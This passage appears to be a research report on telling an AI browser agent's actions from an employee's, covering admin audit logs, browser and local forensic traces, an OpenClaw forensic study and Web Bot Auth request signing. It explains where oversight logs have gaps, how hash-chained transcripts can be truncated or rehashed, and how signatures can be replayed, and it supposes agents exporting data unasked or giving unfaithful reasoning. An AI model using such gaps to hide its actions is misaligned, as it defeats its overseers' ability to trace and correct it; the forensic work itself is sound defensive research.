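Microsoft's documentation is mostly about controlling its agent. Microsoft's *New in Edge for Business* (2026) explains that Purview, its data protection service, can audit or block sensitive prompts and uploads on common consumer AI apps. That would help if Keller pasted customer data into a chatbot, but an export that Copilot made inside the customer database is a different event. It is not established that individual clicks by Copilot or Perplexity's Comet reach an administrator's log.

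| Product | What an administrator can obtain | Retention | Plan | Document and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome (built-in chat) | Prompts, replies, tool calls and text results; no screenshots | 6 years by default | Enterprise | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| Claude Cowork telemetry | Tool events and approval decisions; prompts and page addresses if the employer turns them on | Set by the employer | Team, Enterprise | Anthropic, undated |
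| Codex | Prompts, responses, user, time and model; no clicks, page addresses, screenshots or approvals listed; local coverage unclear | 30 days | Enterprise, Edu | OpenAI, undated; OpenAI, November 2026 |
| ChatGPT Atlas (retired) | No compliance logs | None | Business, Enterprise | OpenAI, June 2026 |
| Gemini in Chrome | Usage reports; browser events with page addresses but no agent field | 6 months for most Workspace logs | Data protection events need Chrome Enterprise Premium | Google, October 2025; Google, May 2026 |
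| Copilot in Edge for Business | Audits of sensitive prompts and uploads to consumer AI apps; a log of clicks is not established | Not established | Agentic browsing needs a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence | Microsoft, May 2026 |
| Perplexity Comet | Not established | Not established | Not established | None |

### Browser policies and site lists

Employers can also limit which sites an agent can use. This can narrow the explanations for an action, although it doesn't record clicks. If Keller's company had barred its agent from the customer database, the agent should not have been able to make the export, so the investigator would first consider Keller, malicious software and agents the policy didn't cover.

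To reason this way, the investigator must know which rules applied at 14:07. OpenAI has recorded changes to its Codex policies in the workspace audit log since September 2026, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*.

The makers' defaults differ. In Edge, Copilot can browse only sites on the employer's allowlist, and Microsoft notes that an empty list effectively disables the feature. Anthropic turns Claude in Chrome on by default for Team customers and most Enterprise customers, but recommends starting with a restrictive allowlist. The same list governs the separate browser in the Claude desktop app. If an employee types a blocked address into that browser, the page still loads but Claude's tools don't work on it, so a visit to a blocked page is more likely to be the employee's than Claude's.

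OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes finer controls, which let administrators decide site by site whether the agent may open pages, upload files or download them. If an administrator had blocked downloads from the customer database, Keller's agent could still have merged duplicates in the browser.

The employer can also decide how long an employee's approval of a site lasts, and employees can't use an approval to override a restriction. Desktop control has its own list of permitted applications, so a company that blocks a site for the browser agent should also consider whether to let the desktop agent open a browser.

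All these rules depend on which account the employee is using. Prajwal Desai's *Configuring Copilot in Microsoft Edge using Intune*, a guide to Microsoft's device management service, says that the Copilot settings do not apply to someone signed in with a personal Microsoft account. Harmonic Security's *Securing ChatGPT Work* (July 2026) says that an employee can likewise run the ChatGPT desktop app on a company laptop under a personal account, where the employer's ChatGPT settings do not apply. Harmonic sells security software, so it has an interest in making such use sound widespread. It gives good reason to think that such use is possible, but not that it is common.

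On a managed laptop, the employer can limit the use of personal accounts. Anthropic provides a Chrome policy that restricts the extension to accounts from a particular organisation, and Harmonic recommends blocking personal ChatGPT accounts where the plan allows it. Such limits are harder to apply on an employee's home computer. If Keller can open the customer database there, she can run any agent under her own subscription. The employer then has no transcript or browser log, and learns of the export only from the database.

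### Enterprise browsers and session recording

An enterprise browser, which an employer configures and monitors, can record events on sites that keep poor logs. Chrome's administrator log can include page addresses, downloads, uploads, pastes and printing, depending on the company's settings and subscription. In Keller's case, this log could confirm that the customer file reached her laptop, which the database can't record.

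Chrome's log has limits even on a managed laptop. Its data protection events, which include file transfers, require the Premium subscription, and Google warns that they include attempted uploads that never finish. The log covers only browsers that the company manages, so a second browser on the same laptop may leave no record. When the agent works inside Chrome, its downloads look like the employee's.

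Google can collect better evidence about extensions. For customers with a licence for its Security Operations product, Chrome reports when an extension reads cookies, opens or changes tabs, or contacts other computers. A record of an agent's extension changing tabs at 14:07 would be evidence that the agent was active then, but it would not show which button the agent clicked. An agent built into the browser would presumably leave no such records.

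Session recording captures the screen itself. *Audit Events*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks, shows that an administrator of the company's enterprise browser, Prisma, can open a live session to an employee's browser, control it remotely and record it.

A recording could show the export dialog opening and what was on the page beforehand. It may also show whether the user or the agent was acting, if a visible sign marks the agent's work. Microsoft, for example, puts a blue hue around the tab in which Copilot is working. An agent in a background tab might not appear in the recording, and a live session helps only if someone started it before the incident.

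An administrator with remote control could also have clicked Export in Keller's browser. Prisma logs administrators' actions separately, recording the administrator's name, network address and the time. This log includes the use of remote control, so an investigator can check whether anyone was using it at 14:07.

### Separate profiles and machines

An employer can make attribution easier by giving the agent its own browser profile, which needs a separate login to the customer database. Keller's edit and the export would then appear under different sessions, as they would with a cloud agent, if the database logs session identifiers. Chrome's log also has a field for the profile's username, which would help if the agent's profile had a different username from Keller's.

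The browsers inside the ChatGPT and Claude desktop apps offer much the same separation. Employees can undo it by importing their cookies, though OpenAI lets administrators block such imports. For desktop control, OpenAI suggests that users who want to keep working in their usual browser ask the agent to use a different one. This advice is meant for convenience, but it also keeps the user's clicks separate from the agent's.

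Employers can identify an agent in more kinds of log if it runs on its own virtual desktop, which has a different device name and usually a different network address from the employee's computer. They can also record the agent's whole screen without recording the employee's other work. However, this adds another computer to maintain and another login for every application.

Neither arrangement proves who clicked, because Keller could use the agent's profile herself or start the agent in her everyday profile. Separation works best when the employer also blocks the agent from the everyday profile and employees have no reason to use the agent's profile.

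### Blocking agents or managing them

The makers of these tools have given some of the strongest advice to restrict them. OpenAI told companies not to use Atlas with regulated, confidential or production data. It recommended a small pilot with test data, and told companies that needed audit logs Atlas lacked to treat the browser as out of scope. When Google introduced Gemini in Chrome for workplaces in October 2025, it blocked the feature for customers who had signed its HIPAA agreement.

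Microsoft's *Edge for Business presents the world's first secure enterprise AI browser* (2025) recommended starting with a short list of approved sites. According to Microsoft's *Configure browsing with Copilot*, the preview was closed to organisations in the European Economic Area as of May 2026.

An employer can also turn the features off. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* shows settings that disable browser use and computer use in Codex. Doing so is reasonable where an unexplained export would be very damaging and the employer could not explain it from the available logs. These settings do not stop an employee from using another company's agent.

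Google argues for managed use. Berschadski stresses that an agent can export only what the employee can, though an application's own permission check already imposes that limit on any agent in the employee's session. He also notes that Chrome's auto browse stops for approval before it finalises a contract, makes a payment or sends a mass email.

These checks could prevent harm, but they might not have stopped the 14:07 export. Google says auto browse aims to ask before it modifies data or submits a form. It might have asked before the merges, but exporting a report may not count as either action.

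The Next Web's *Google wants Chrome to be your AI colleague* reports a claim by Google, which sells Chrome's data restrictions, that organisations using them saw a 50% reduction in transfers of content to unauthorised AI platforms. The figure concerns data that people send to AI tools, so it is little evidence of whether a company can trace an agent's actions. Some of the reduction could come from employees moving to devices that Chrome's reports don't cover.

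Harmonic's argument for managed use is more relevant to attribution. Employees may already be running agents under personal accounts, and Harmonic advises companies to find this use first and move it into a workspace they control. How much this helps attribution depends on what the approved product records. A company that allows Claude in Chrome on an Enterprise plan, with transcripts switched on, can often check the agent's steps. A company that allowed Atlas had no compliance log, so an investigator there was hardly better off than if the use had been unapproved.

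### What employees give up

A detailed transcript can clear an employee. If Keller's employer suspects her of taking the customer list to a competitor, a tool call showing that the agent exported the list is about the best evidence she could have. But the transcript also gives the employer everything else she typed to the agent and much of what the agent read.

Anthropic does not mask web addresses, passwords or personal data in its transcripts, and it advises customers to treat the transcripts as sensitive. If Keller also asked the agent to find a doctor's appointment in her personal email, the text of that message could stay in the company's transcripts for six years. The transcripts would also contain details of customers, who never used the agent.

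Employees may misunderstand what their privacy controls hide from their employer. Since October 2026, ChatGPT Enterprise users have been able to lock a chat behind a PIN. OpenAI still includes locked chats in the compliance export, because the PIN controls access only within ChatGPT. Similarly, when an employee deletes a conversation in Anthropic's add-ins for Microsoft 365 and Google's office apps, it is removed only from the add-in, and the administrator can still retrieve it.

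Screenshots are more intrusive than text because they capture whatever is in view, such as a message from a colleague or a bank balance. OpenAI advises users to keep sensitive apps closed while its desktop agent works. Anthropic leaves images out of its export, which spares employees some of this exposure but also removes evidence that might have shown what a click did.

Employers can collect less data. They can leave the text of prompts out of Cowork's telemetry and still see when the agent used a tool and whether software approved it. That reduced telemetry also includes the paths of folders the user connected, and the user's email address if the company gets Claude directly from Anthropic. A company can also keep records for less time, but if it kept them for 30 days and discovered the export after 60, Keller would have lost the record that might have cleared her.

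OpenAI's Computer History gives the employee more control. This optional feature of the ChatGPT app for Mac records a person's interactions with chosen apps and websites, without screenshots or sound, so that ChatGPT can use them as context. An administrator has to permit it, but each employee decides whether to turn it on and can pause it or delete entries. It is therefore weak evidence in a dispute, since the person under suspicion can delete the relevant entries.

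Access to the records also needs to be tracked. Prisma's log shows which administrator started a live session with which employee, and whether anyone recorded it. OpenAI lets only a workspace owner grant permission to export conversations, and it logs every authenticated request to its compliance service. These measures give an employee some means of finding out later who looked, though they don't make the monitoring less intrusive. A separate profile for the agent protects employees more directly, because an agent that isn't logged in to Keller's personal email can't copy her messages into a transcript.

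## What remains on the user's device

A local agent leaves traces on the laptop it runs on. Keller's browser has a history of pages and downloads, and the agent's program may have saved her conversation with it. Her employer can examine these files even if the customer database's log has expired. A forensic examiner usually copies the whole drive and works from the copy, so that opening a file doesn't change the original's timestamps.

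### Browser files

Chrome, Edge and Comet are built on Chromium, Google's open-source browser, so they keep similar files. Most of these files have no place to record who was browsing.

| File or folder | What it can show | Does it separate agent from person? |
|---|---|---|
| History | Page addresses, visit times and downloads | Partly, for Gemini in Chrome; other agents' visits may look like the user's |
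| Cache | Copies of text, images and scripts that the browser loaded | No |
| Session restore files | Tabs open when the browser last closed or crashed | Rarely, for example if a tab's saved state includes the agent's panel |
| Extension folders and storage | Installed extensions, their permissions and sometimes their saved data | They show that an agent was available, but seldom that it clicked |
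| IndexedDB | Data that websites and extensions store in the browser, such as chat messages | Only if the agent saved its steps there |

According to Google, Chrome's history shows an icon beside pages that Gemini visited. Venkat reports in *Chrome's AI history search splits your activity from Gemini "Auto Browse"* that Chrome's AI-powered history search also sorts results under "You" and "Auto browse". If Keller had used Gemini, her history might show that Gemini opened the report page at 14:06. It would not show who clicked Export, because a click can start a download without opening a new page.

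An examiner who reads the history database directly needs to find out where Chrome stores this label. An older version of Chromium's source code classes each visit as synchronised from elsewhere, browsed by the user, or added by an extension. Google Cloud's *VisitSource*, a similar list for security logs, includes imports from other browsers but has no value for an agent. A forensic tool that reads only a visit's origin could therefore list Gemini's visits as Keller's. The extension value probably doesn't identify Claude in Chrome either. It appears to mark entries that an extension wrote into the history, while pages opened when an extension clicks a link may count as ordinary browsing.

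Less obvious files can help show what the person was doing. SANS, a security training organisation, describes a Chrome database of website notifications that survives when the user deletes the browsing history. In one examiner's experience, it held more than six months of Google Calendar notifications. A reminder of a 14:00 meeting would be some reason to think that Keller was away from her desk at 14:07, though she may have skipped the meeting.

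### Copilot in Edge and Gemini in Chrome

The assistants in Edge and Chrome may leave parts of their conversations in the browser profile. On Windows, each browser keeps its profiles in a "User Data" folder under the user's local application data, and the first profile is called "Default". These are the main folders to search inside a profile:

- `IndexedDB`, in both browsers
- `Service Worker\CacheStorage`, in Edge
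- `Service Worker\ScriptCache`, in Chrome
- `Sync Data\LevelDB`, in Chrome

Service workers are scripts that a site runs in the background, and their caches hold code and saved responses. Chrome also has a folder for data that it synchronises with the user's Google account, and this folder might include some of Gemini's session data.

It is uncertain how much of a conversation these folders contain. Google's help page directs users to Gemini Apps Activity, which belongs to their account, for past chats and does not describe a copy on the laptop. IRFlow Timeline's *AI Query History and AI App Artifacts* is the guide to a program that extracts AI conversations from computers under investigation, but the program extracts no messages from browser profiles. It reports only that a profile may contain traces of Copilot or Gemini, and the guide suggests collecting the profile separately or asking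 the vendor for an export. A folder named after Gemini's website could also come from an ordinary chat in which no agent acted.

Some examiners also search WebCacheV01.dat, a Windows database, for the times when Edge contacted Copilot's servers. Internet Explorer and the original Edge kept their history there, but today's Edge keeps its history in Chromium's files. Finding no Copilot address in the database is therefore weak evidence that Edge didn't contact Copilot, and an examiner who finds one should check which program made the request.

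Deleted conversations may be partly recoverable because of how the browser stores them. IndexedDB uses a database called LevelDB, which marks a record as deleted but leaves the old value in an earlier file until a clean-up, called compaction, rewrites the files without it. Jeong, Lee and Park (2024) examined this format in *MIC Memory analysis of IndexedDB data on Chromium based applications* and explored whether complete and partial remnants of old data remain. Their work makes recovery plausible, but they studied Chromium applications generally, so it does not show that anyone can recover a cleared Copilot or Gemini prompt.

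If the browser deletes the whole folder, the examiner has to search the drive's free space, which many solid-state drives soon erase. The examiner could also check session restore files, particularly after a crash.

If the examiner recovered Keller's request to merge duplicates, it would establish what she asked for. To attribute the export, the examiner would also need a saved step in which the agent chose to export, and none of these sources shows that Copilot or Gemini saves such steps on the device.

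### Transcripts on the laptop

Some desktop agents save their steps locally. Anthropic documents the local files of a version of Claude Desktop that sends its model requests to a provider chosen by the company deploying it. For each chat or Cowork session that runs on the device, the app writes a file called audit.jsonl with the full text of the user's prompts, Claude's replies, and the inputs and results of its tools, along with permission decisions. No setting turns the file off. The independent program pond reads a file of the same name for each Cowork session from the Mac app's usual folder, according to its source file *claude_desktop_app.rs*.

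If Keller's agent made the export in such a session, the file should contain both her instruction and the tool call. It may be the best evidence on the laptop, and an administrator can read it because the app doesn't encrypt it. But the app removes the file whenever Keller deletes the session.

The app sometimes protects the entries with a keyed hash, a short value that it computes from the entry and a secret key. It links each hash to the entries before it, roughly like this:

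```
hash(n) = HMAC(key, entry(n) + hash(n−1))
```

If someone changes a log entry without the key, its hash no longer matches, but Anthropic warns that removing entries from the end leaves a shorter chain that still matches. The app stores the key in a file beside the log, so a person who can edit the log may also be able to compute new hashes. Without a key, the app writes unsigned entries. The app doesn't check the hashes in either case, so an examiner has to check them.

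Claude Code, which can start tasks in Claude in Chrome, keeps its transcripts in a `.claude` folder. *Lab Notes* (2026), a practitioner's examination of these files, found no protection against tampering beyond ordinary file permissions. It recommends that companies send agent logs to a protected server and set an alert for anyone deleting or changing them in bulk.

OpenAI's Codex writes files under `.codex` that contain messages, tool calls and reasoning events, according to the IRFlow Timeline guide. These files could help an employer whose compliance export omits local sessions. But the guide discusses shell commands and file edits, so it is unclear whether the files also record each click in a browser.

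IRFlow Timeline can recover full messages from versions of the ChatGPT desktop app that saved them in a local database, but only titles and times from some others. Newer Mac versions encrypt local conversations with a key in the Mac's Keychain, so IRFlow Timeline can report only that those files exist.

A browser inside a desktop app should store its files separately from the user's everyday browser. In *My Security Sensor Just Flagged My AI Assistant*, a user reports that on his Windows computer, the browser inside Claude Desktop wrote to the same folder as his everyday Edge browser, including its cookies and cache. This is one person's observation, and the cause may be a fault on his machine. An examiner should still check which program wrote to a profile before attributing everything in it to the person.

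### Process records

Operating systems and monitoring software can record when a program started and which other program launched it. DTEX, which sells such software, describes its tests in *Detecting Claude Cowork Insider Threat Activity*. In one test, the tester sent an instruction from a phone to Cowork on a Windows computer. Cowork used the Chrome extension to enter Salesforce through the user's open session, had Salesforce's AI summarise at-risk sales, and pasted the summary into a draft email in Outlook. The task took 24 minutes.

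DTEX found that such agents typically run under the user's account but can often be identified by the chain of programs that launched them. On every run, the Claude app started a second program with recognisable settings, and Cowork ran a command that checked for rival programming tools. Records of such activity could establish that Cowork was active on Keller's laptop at 14:07.

They are much weaker evidence of a click inside the browser. Chrome is already running, and clicking Export starts no new program, whether Keller or an agent clicks. An agent built into the browser may not have a recognisable program of its own. Windows can flag simulated mouse clicks to software listening at the time, but it doesn't keep a list of clicks for an examiner to read later.

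DTEX also captured messages from the browser extension to Anthropic, including requests to find particular buttons on a page. A request to find the Export button just before 14:07 would be strong evidence against Keller having clicked it herself. An ordinary laptop doesn't save these messages, so they would be available only if the company was already inspecting the traffic.

Even DTEX's software could not read the instructions from the phone or directly detect which files Claude read. Windows also recorded its own core software as the creator of an archive that Cowork had written.

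According to Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*, Cowork's agent runs inside a Linux virtual machine on a Mac, while its computer-use feature clicks and types on the ordinary desktop. The Mac's own records may therefore show that the virtual machine was running but not which commands ran inside it.

### The OpenClaw study

The most thorough examination of an agent's local traces is of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers or rented servers. Users typically give it tasks through chat apps such as Telegram, and it can run commands, send email and control a browser. It saves far more on the device than most browser agents are known to.

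Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, installed it on a Linux virtual machine. They first read its source code to see where it might store data. They then copied the disk before and after performing one action, and used a script to list every file that had appeared, disappeared or changed its name, content or timestamp between the two copies. After filtering out background activity, they compared what they had recovered with what they had done.

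Their method let them follow a task through the agent's loop:

1. The user's message goes into the session transcript with a timestamp. A message from Telegram may also carry the sender's name and user ID.
2. OpenClaw assembles the model's context from memory files, settings and the conversation so far. It does not save the assembled context, so an examiner can only approximate it.
3. The model's reasoning goes into the transcript if the model's provider returns it. The providers of Claude and Gemini return summaries instead of the full text.
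4. Each tool call appears with its name, inputs and an identifier, and the result appears under the same identifier. For a shell command, the entry may include how long it took and whether it failed.
5. Scheduled tasks have their own run history, which can reveal actions with no user request just before them.

The label "user" in an OpenClaw transcript does not always mean that a person wrote the message. OpenClaw can start a subagent, a helper that takes on part of a task. In the subagent's transcript, the main agent's instructions appear under the role "user".

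Gruber and Hilgert also found a way to detect some tampering. OpenClaw logs tool calls separately from the transcript, so a call that appears only in the log suggests that someone edited the transcript. OpenClaw's clean-up routine deletes log files older than 24 hours. Transcripts last longer, because when the user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript file, adding "deleted" and the time.

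The study sorts an agent's traces into five groups, which it calls planes. The right-hand column below lists places where a browser agent might leave similar evidence.

| Plane | Traces in OpenClaw | Possible counterpart for a browser agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | Reasoning text or summaries | Usually with the agent's maker, if it keeps them |
| Identity and configuration | Settings, their backups and credentials | Extension version, permissions and site approvals |
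| Knowledge and recall | Memory files and a profile of the user | Saved memories and the page's content at the time |
| Communication | Messages, attachments and chat-app settings | The side panel's chat, on the device or in the user's account |
| Actions and effects | Tool calls, results and scheduled runs | A local transcript if there is one; history and downloads |

Gruber and Hilgert checked the scheme against published lists of traces from AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and from ChatGPT's mobile app. All the traces fitted under its five headings, but the headings are broad enough to fit most kinds of evidence, so the check does little to show that they are the best five. They are still useful as a checklist. For example, the earlier AutoGen study had not looked for reasoning or structured records of actions.

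The study also found that the same request did not always leave the same traces. When asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks. Gruber and Hilgert attribute this to chance in the model's choices, slight differences in its context between runs, and different responses from outside services. Settings files and folder layouts stayed the same across runs, while reasoning, tool choices and the agent's own notes varied.

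They describe the model as an added layer of abstraction between a person's request and the traces on the disk. An examiner can often trace a file created by ordinary software back to the command that created it, but the same request to an agent can produce different sets of files. If Keller's employer repeats her request and the agent merges the duplicates without exporting anything, the agent may still have made the first export.

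An examiner also cannot assume that the model's stated reasons are its actual ones. Gruber and Hilgert cite research showing that reasoning models often omit what influenced their answers. A summary in which the agent planned to export the list would be good evidence that it did so, but weaker evidence of why.

They propose sorting each action into one of four categories: the user instructed it directly, the agent inferred it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent started it on its own, or there isn't enough evidence to tell. Keller asked for the merges, so they belong in the first category. An export to find duplicates in a spreadsheet would fit the second. An action caused by a prompt injection is harder to place, because the instruction would come from neither Keller nor the agent.

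### What carries over to browser agents

The file names and retention periods are specific to OpenClaw. Gruber and Hilgert studied one version on one Linux system and did not examine the computer's memory or network traffic. They also did not test whether someone can tell an agent's clicks from a person's in a shared browser.

An employer could apply this method by setting up a spare laptop with the same browser and agent versions as Keller's, copying the disk, and having the agent export a test report. A tester could then restore the disk from the copy and export the same report by hand. Files that change only in the agent's run would be worth looking for on Keller's laptop. Because an agent's behavior varies between runs, the employer should repeat the test several times.

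There appears to be no published forensic examination of Comet or Claude in Chrome as browser agents. Zenity Labs' *Perplexity Comet* reverse-engineered Comet and found that its agent acts through browser extensions and a side panel that loads from Perplexity's website. That suggests where an examiner could search, but Zenity Labs did not test what could be recovered. DTEX's tests come closest to a forensic examination of Claude in Chrome, but they relied on monitoring software that was already running.

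The ChatGPT app has had more attention. In *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application*, Shahid and Imteaj (2025) looked for recoverable traces of its use, but they studied it as a chat program, before it gained its current browser and desktop tools. Other examiners have mostly studied software that is easier to examine locally. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) covers three programs for running models on one's own computer, and Intrinsec's *AI Agents X Digital Forensics 01* covers the programming agent OpenCode.

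### Cloud agents

A cloud agent's browser keeps its history, cache and downloads on the provider's computer. If Keller had used one, her laptop might show that she opened ChatGPT at about 14:02 and edited a phone number in the customer database at 14:05. It would probably contain no trace of the export unless she later downloaded the file. The file's absence would be some evidence that the export happened elsewhere, but would not identify who requested it.

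Gemini Spark can switch between browsers during a task, so it may leave browsing data in both the local and the remote browser. If the local history stops at 14:04, the agent may have finished, or Keller may have closed her laptop while the agent continued remotely. For a task started from a phone, the examiner may need the phone as well.

### Encryption, sync, deletion and updates

Full-disk encryption makes a copied drive unreadable without the key. An employer usually holds a recovery key for a company laptop, but may not for an employee's home computer. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* recommends disk encryption because Cowork keeps its conversation history locally. Encryption that protects Keller's transcript from a thief can also prevent an investigator who lacks the key from reading it.

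Private browsing leaves even less. Jeong and colleagues note that Chromium's incognito mode keeps the data of active sessions only in memory, so an examiner must copy the memory while the computer is still on. Kosmas (2025), in *Scrutinizing A Web-Based LLM in Private Browsing Mode*, analysed memory this way for a web chatbot.

Synchronisation can add a visit to the history of a device where it didn't happen. If Keller's home computer shares her Chrome history, the report page may appear there although she opened it at the office. The origin field in Chromium's database should mark such a visit as synced. Sync can also hinder recovery, since deleting history on one device can remove it from the others.

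Automatic deletion depends on settings that may have changed since the incident. In the version of Claude Desktop that Anthropic documents, sessions stay until the user deletes them, unless the user's employer has set them to be deleted after a period of inactivity, which can be from one day to ten years. Some employers have used a separate setting to exempt employees from this limit, for example during a legal dispute. That setting will stop working on 17 December 2026, and Claude Desktop will then delete those employees' sessions once they have been idle for longer than whatever limit applies.

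Updates also change where the evidence is stored. Earlier Windows versions of the same app kept their data in a different folder, and some installations may still have files there. IRFlow Timeline labels one Claude folder as "legacy", but according to Anthropic's documentation, the app still writes its audit files to a folder of that name. An examiner who skipped the folder because of that label could miss the transcript of the export. The examiner should record the exact version of the browser and the agent, and turn off automatic updates before starting either program.

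## Signing requests to show that software sent them

Transcripts and device files help an investigator only if they still exist when needed. If the agent instead identified itself in each request, the customer database could record at 14:07 that the export came from software. Automated programs have long identified themselves by name and network address. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, adds a digital signature, which is much harder to fake.

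### Names and address lists

OpenAI's search crawler, which collects pages for ChatGPT's search results, puts its name, OAI-SearchBot, in its User-Agent string. Anyone can send that name, but OpenAI also publishes the IP ranges that the crawler uses, so a website can check whether a request came from one of them. AWS's *Bot Management*, a guide to the firewall sold by Amazon's cloud business, gives a one-line command that sends a request under the name of Google's crawler. The firewall labels that request unverified because it doesn't come from one of Google's addresses.

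Attackers already pose as AI agents. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports 414,210 visits to one online marketplace in which bots posing as AI agents tried out stolen passwords. Cequence, which sells protection against bots, describes in *AI Agent Impersonation* a single attacker who posed as 32 different AI bots.

Pogorelec also reports the reverse, a real agent that presented itself as a desktop browser. An agent may do this without intending to deceive. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the current draft of Web Bot Auth, that an agent running on Chromium may send Chromium's usual user-agent string so that pages display correctly.

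A published list of addresses may not show which company runs an agent, because a company that rents servers uses the cloud platform's addresses, which the platform may also publish as its own. Dedicated addresses are expensive and can have a bad reputation from a previous owner. A list doesn't help identify local agents, which use the user's address. Agents could instead share a secret password with each website, but Meunier and Major consider this impractical beyond a few selected partners.

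### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth relies on a pair of linked keys. The agent's operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Only the private key can produce a signature that the public key will verify, so a website can check a signature without being able to forge one. The procedure builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard from February 2024 for signing parts of a web request:

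1. The operator creates the key pair and publishes the public key in a file, known as a key directory, on its own domain. The usual path is `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`.
2. The agent chooses which parts of a request to sign. It writes them out in a fixed format, called the signature base, and signs that text with the private key.
3. The agent adds three headers to the request. Signature-Agent gives the address of the key directory, Signature-Input lists the signed parts, and Signature contains the signature itself.
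4. The website fetches the key directory, unless it already has a recent copy, and picks out the right public key.
5. The website rebuilds the signature base from the request it received and checks the signature against it. If any signed part has changed, the check fails.

The sender can write any address in Signature-Agent, so the address is unverified until the website completes the fourth step. The site also has to look up the key at that address. Otherwise, an attacker could publish their own key, sign with it, and name chatgpt.com as the signer, and a site that already knew the key would accept the signature and attribute the request to OpenAI.

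Meunier and Major advise sites to distinguish three outcomes of a signature check: the signature is verified, it is invalid, or the site can't decide, for example because it couldn't reach the key directory. They also warn against drawing conclusions from a missing signature. Most web requests are unsigned, so an unsigned export wouldn't be evidence that Keller made it herself.

### A signed request

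In August 2025, the programmer Simon Willison asked ChatGPT's agent to visit a page on his website that logged each request's headers. He published the result, as Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT agent's user-agent*. These are the headers that matter here, with long values cut short and the list of signed parts left for the table below:

```
Host: simonwillison.net
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 (Macintosh; ...) ... Chrome/138.0.0.0 ...
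Signature-Agent: "https://chatgpt.com"
Signature-Input: sig1=(...);
    created=1754340838;
    keyid="otMqcjr1...";
    expires=1754344438;
    nonce="_8jbGwfL...";
    tag="web-bot-auth";
    alg="ed25519"
Signature: sig1=:1AxfqHocTf69...:
```

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `Signature-Agent` | The domain where the site can find the public key |
| `"@authority" "@method" "@path" "signature-agent"` | The signed parts: the site's name, the type of request, the page's path and the Signature-Agent header |
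| `created` | When the agent signed: 20:53:58 UTC on 4 August 2025 |
| `expires` | When the signature stops being valid: one hour later |
| `keyid` | A fingerprint of the public key, which picks it out from others in the directory |
| `nonce` | A random value intended for one use |
| `tag` | The purpose of the signature |
| `alg` | The signature algorithm |
| `Signature` | The signature itself |

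To check it, the server would rebuild this text:

```
"@authority": simonwillison.net
"@method": GET
"@path": /test-url-context
"signature-agent": "https://chatgpt.com"
"@signature-params": ("@authority" "@method" "@path" "signature-agent");created=1754340838;...
```

The last line repeats the contents of Signature-Input, so nobody can extend the expiry time without breaking the signature.

The User-Agent string matched ordinary Chrome on a Mac, but another header gave the operating system as Linux. In a log that kept only the User-Agent string, the request would have looked like a person's visit.

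Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* reproduces OpenAI's key directory from around that time. The directory contains a key with the same ID, valid from 1 January to 8 August 2025. Directory operators are supposed to remove expired keys, so an investigator who wants to recheck a signature months later needs a saved copy of the public key.

A genuine signature can also fail because of a mistake by the website. The ticket seller SeatGeek checks signatures from ChatGPT's agent in its own gateway, the server that receives requests before the application does. Its engineers list several errors they had to avoid, such as including a page's query parameters in the path and assuming the signed parts always come in the same order. An "invalid" result in a log is therefore weak evidence of forgery until someone has tested the site's software on signatures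 known to be genuine.

The current draft writes Signature-Agent slightly differently, as `sig1="https://chatgpt.com"`, to link it to a particular signature. Sites may still accept the older form.

### Signed parts, expiry and replay

A signature protects only the parts of a request that it covers. The draft requires an agent to sign the Signature-Agent header and either the site's name or the full address of the page. If the agent signs the site's name but not the full address, anyone who obtains the signature can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires (a replay). Encryption hides requests from most outsiders, but a proxy that handles them could replay a signature. In Keller's case, someone could take the signature from a request to view one contact and attach it to the export request. This would not work with OpenAI's signature, which also covers the type of request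 and the path.

The draft has no standard way to sign the body of a request directly. A signature over the path alone would show that an agent edited contact 18842, but not the new phone number in the body. To cover the body, an agent can add a Content-Digest header, which contains a short value computed from the body, and sign that header. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated traffic only reads pages, and computing the value would require agents to hold each body in memory before sending it. This makes sense for crawlers, but agents that edit records and submit orders have much more reason to sign the body.

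OpenAI's signature didn't cover a cookie either. If a signed request arrives with Keller's session cookie, the application can conclude that the request used her session and carried a signature from OpenAI's key, but nothing in the signature connects it to her account. The draft lets agents sign additional headers, so an agent could sign the cookie too if its maker chose to.

Signatures that expire quickly give an attacker less time to reuse a captured request. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours, and OpenAI's lasted one hour. If the lifetime is very short, a valid signature can be rejected because the two computers' clocks disagree.

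A website can stop replay altogether by remembering each nonce and rejecting any request that repeats one. A large site has to share this list among all the servers that might receive a request, and the draft lets each site decide whether that is worth the effort. Sites can also ask the sender for a fresh signature. If a site doesn't track nonces, two signed exports in its log could be one request from the agent and a replay of it.

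Checking every signature takes computing time, so the draft also describes a shortcut in which a site verifies one signed request and then issues a session credential for later ones. This could make the later requests harder to attribute. If the log contains a signed login at 14:02 and an unsigned export at 14:07, someone else could have copied the credential in between and sent the export.

A stolen private key is more serious than a stolen signature, because the thief can sign anything. The draft has no procedure for revoking a key. The operator can remove the key from the directory, but websites may continue to accept it until their saved copies of the directory expire, which takes a day in the draft's example.

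### The draft and the proposed agent card

Meunier, of Cloudflare, first published the proposal as an individual draft, and Major, of Google, later joined as an author. After several versions, they renamed it and merged it with a separate document about key directories. An IETF working group adopted the proposal on 1 September 2026. The draft's official history, IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), lists no later revision. Meunier and Major intend the proposal to become a standard, but it is still a draft and will expire on 5 March 2027 unless they update it.

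Companies began signing requests before the standard was finished. OpenAI introduced signatures for its agent on 25 July 2025, according to DataDome, which sells bot detection. OpenAI's help page still gives the Signature-Agent header as a bare address, as in Willison's log.

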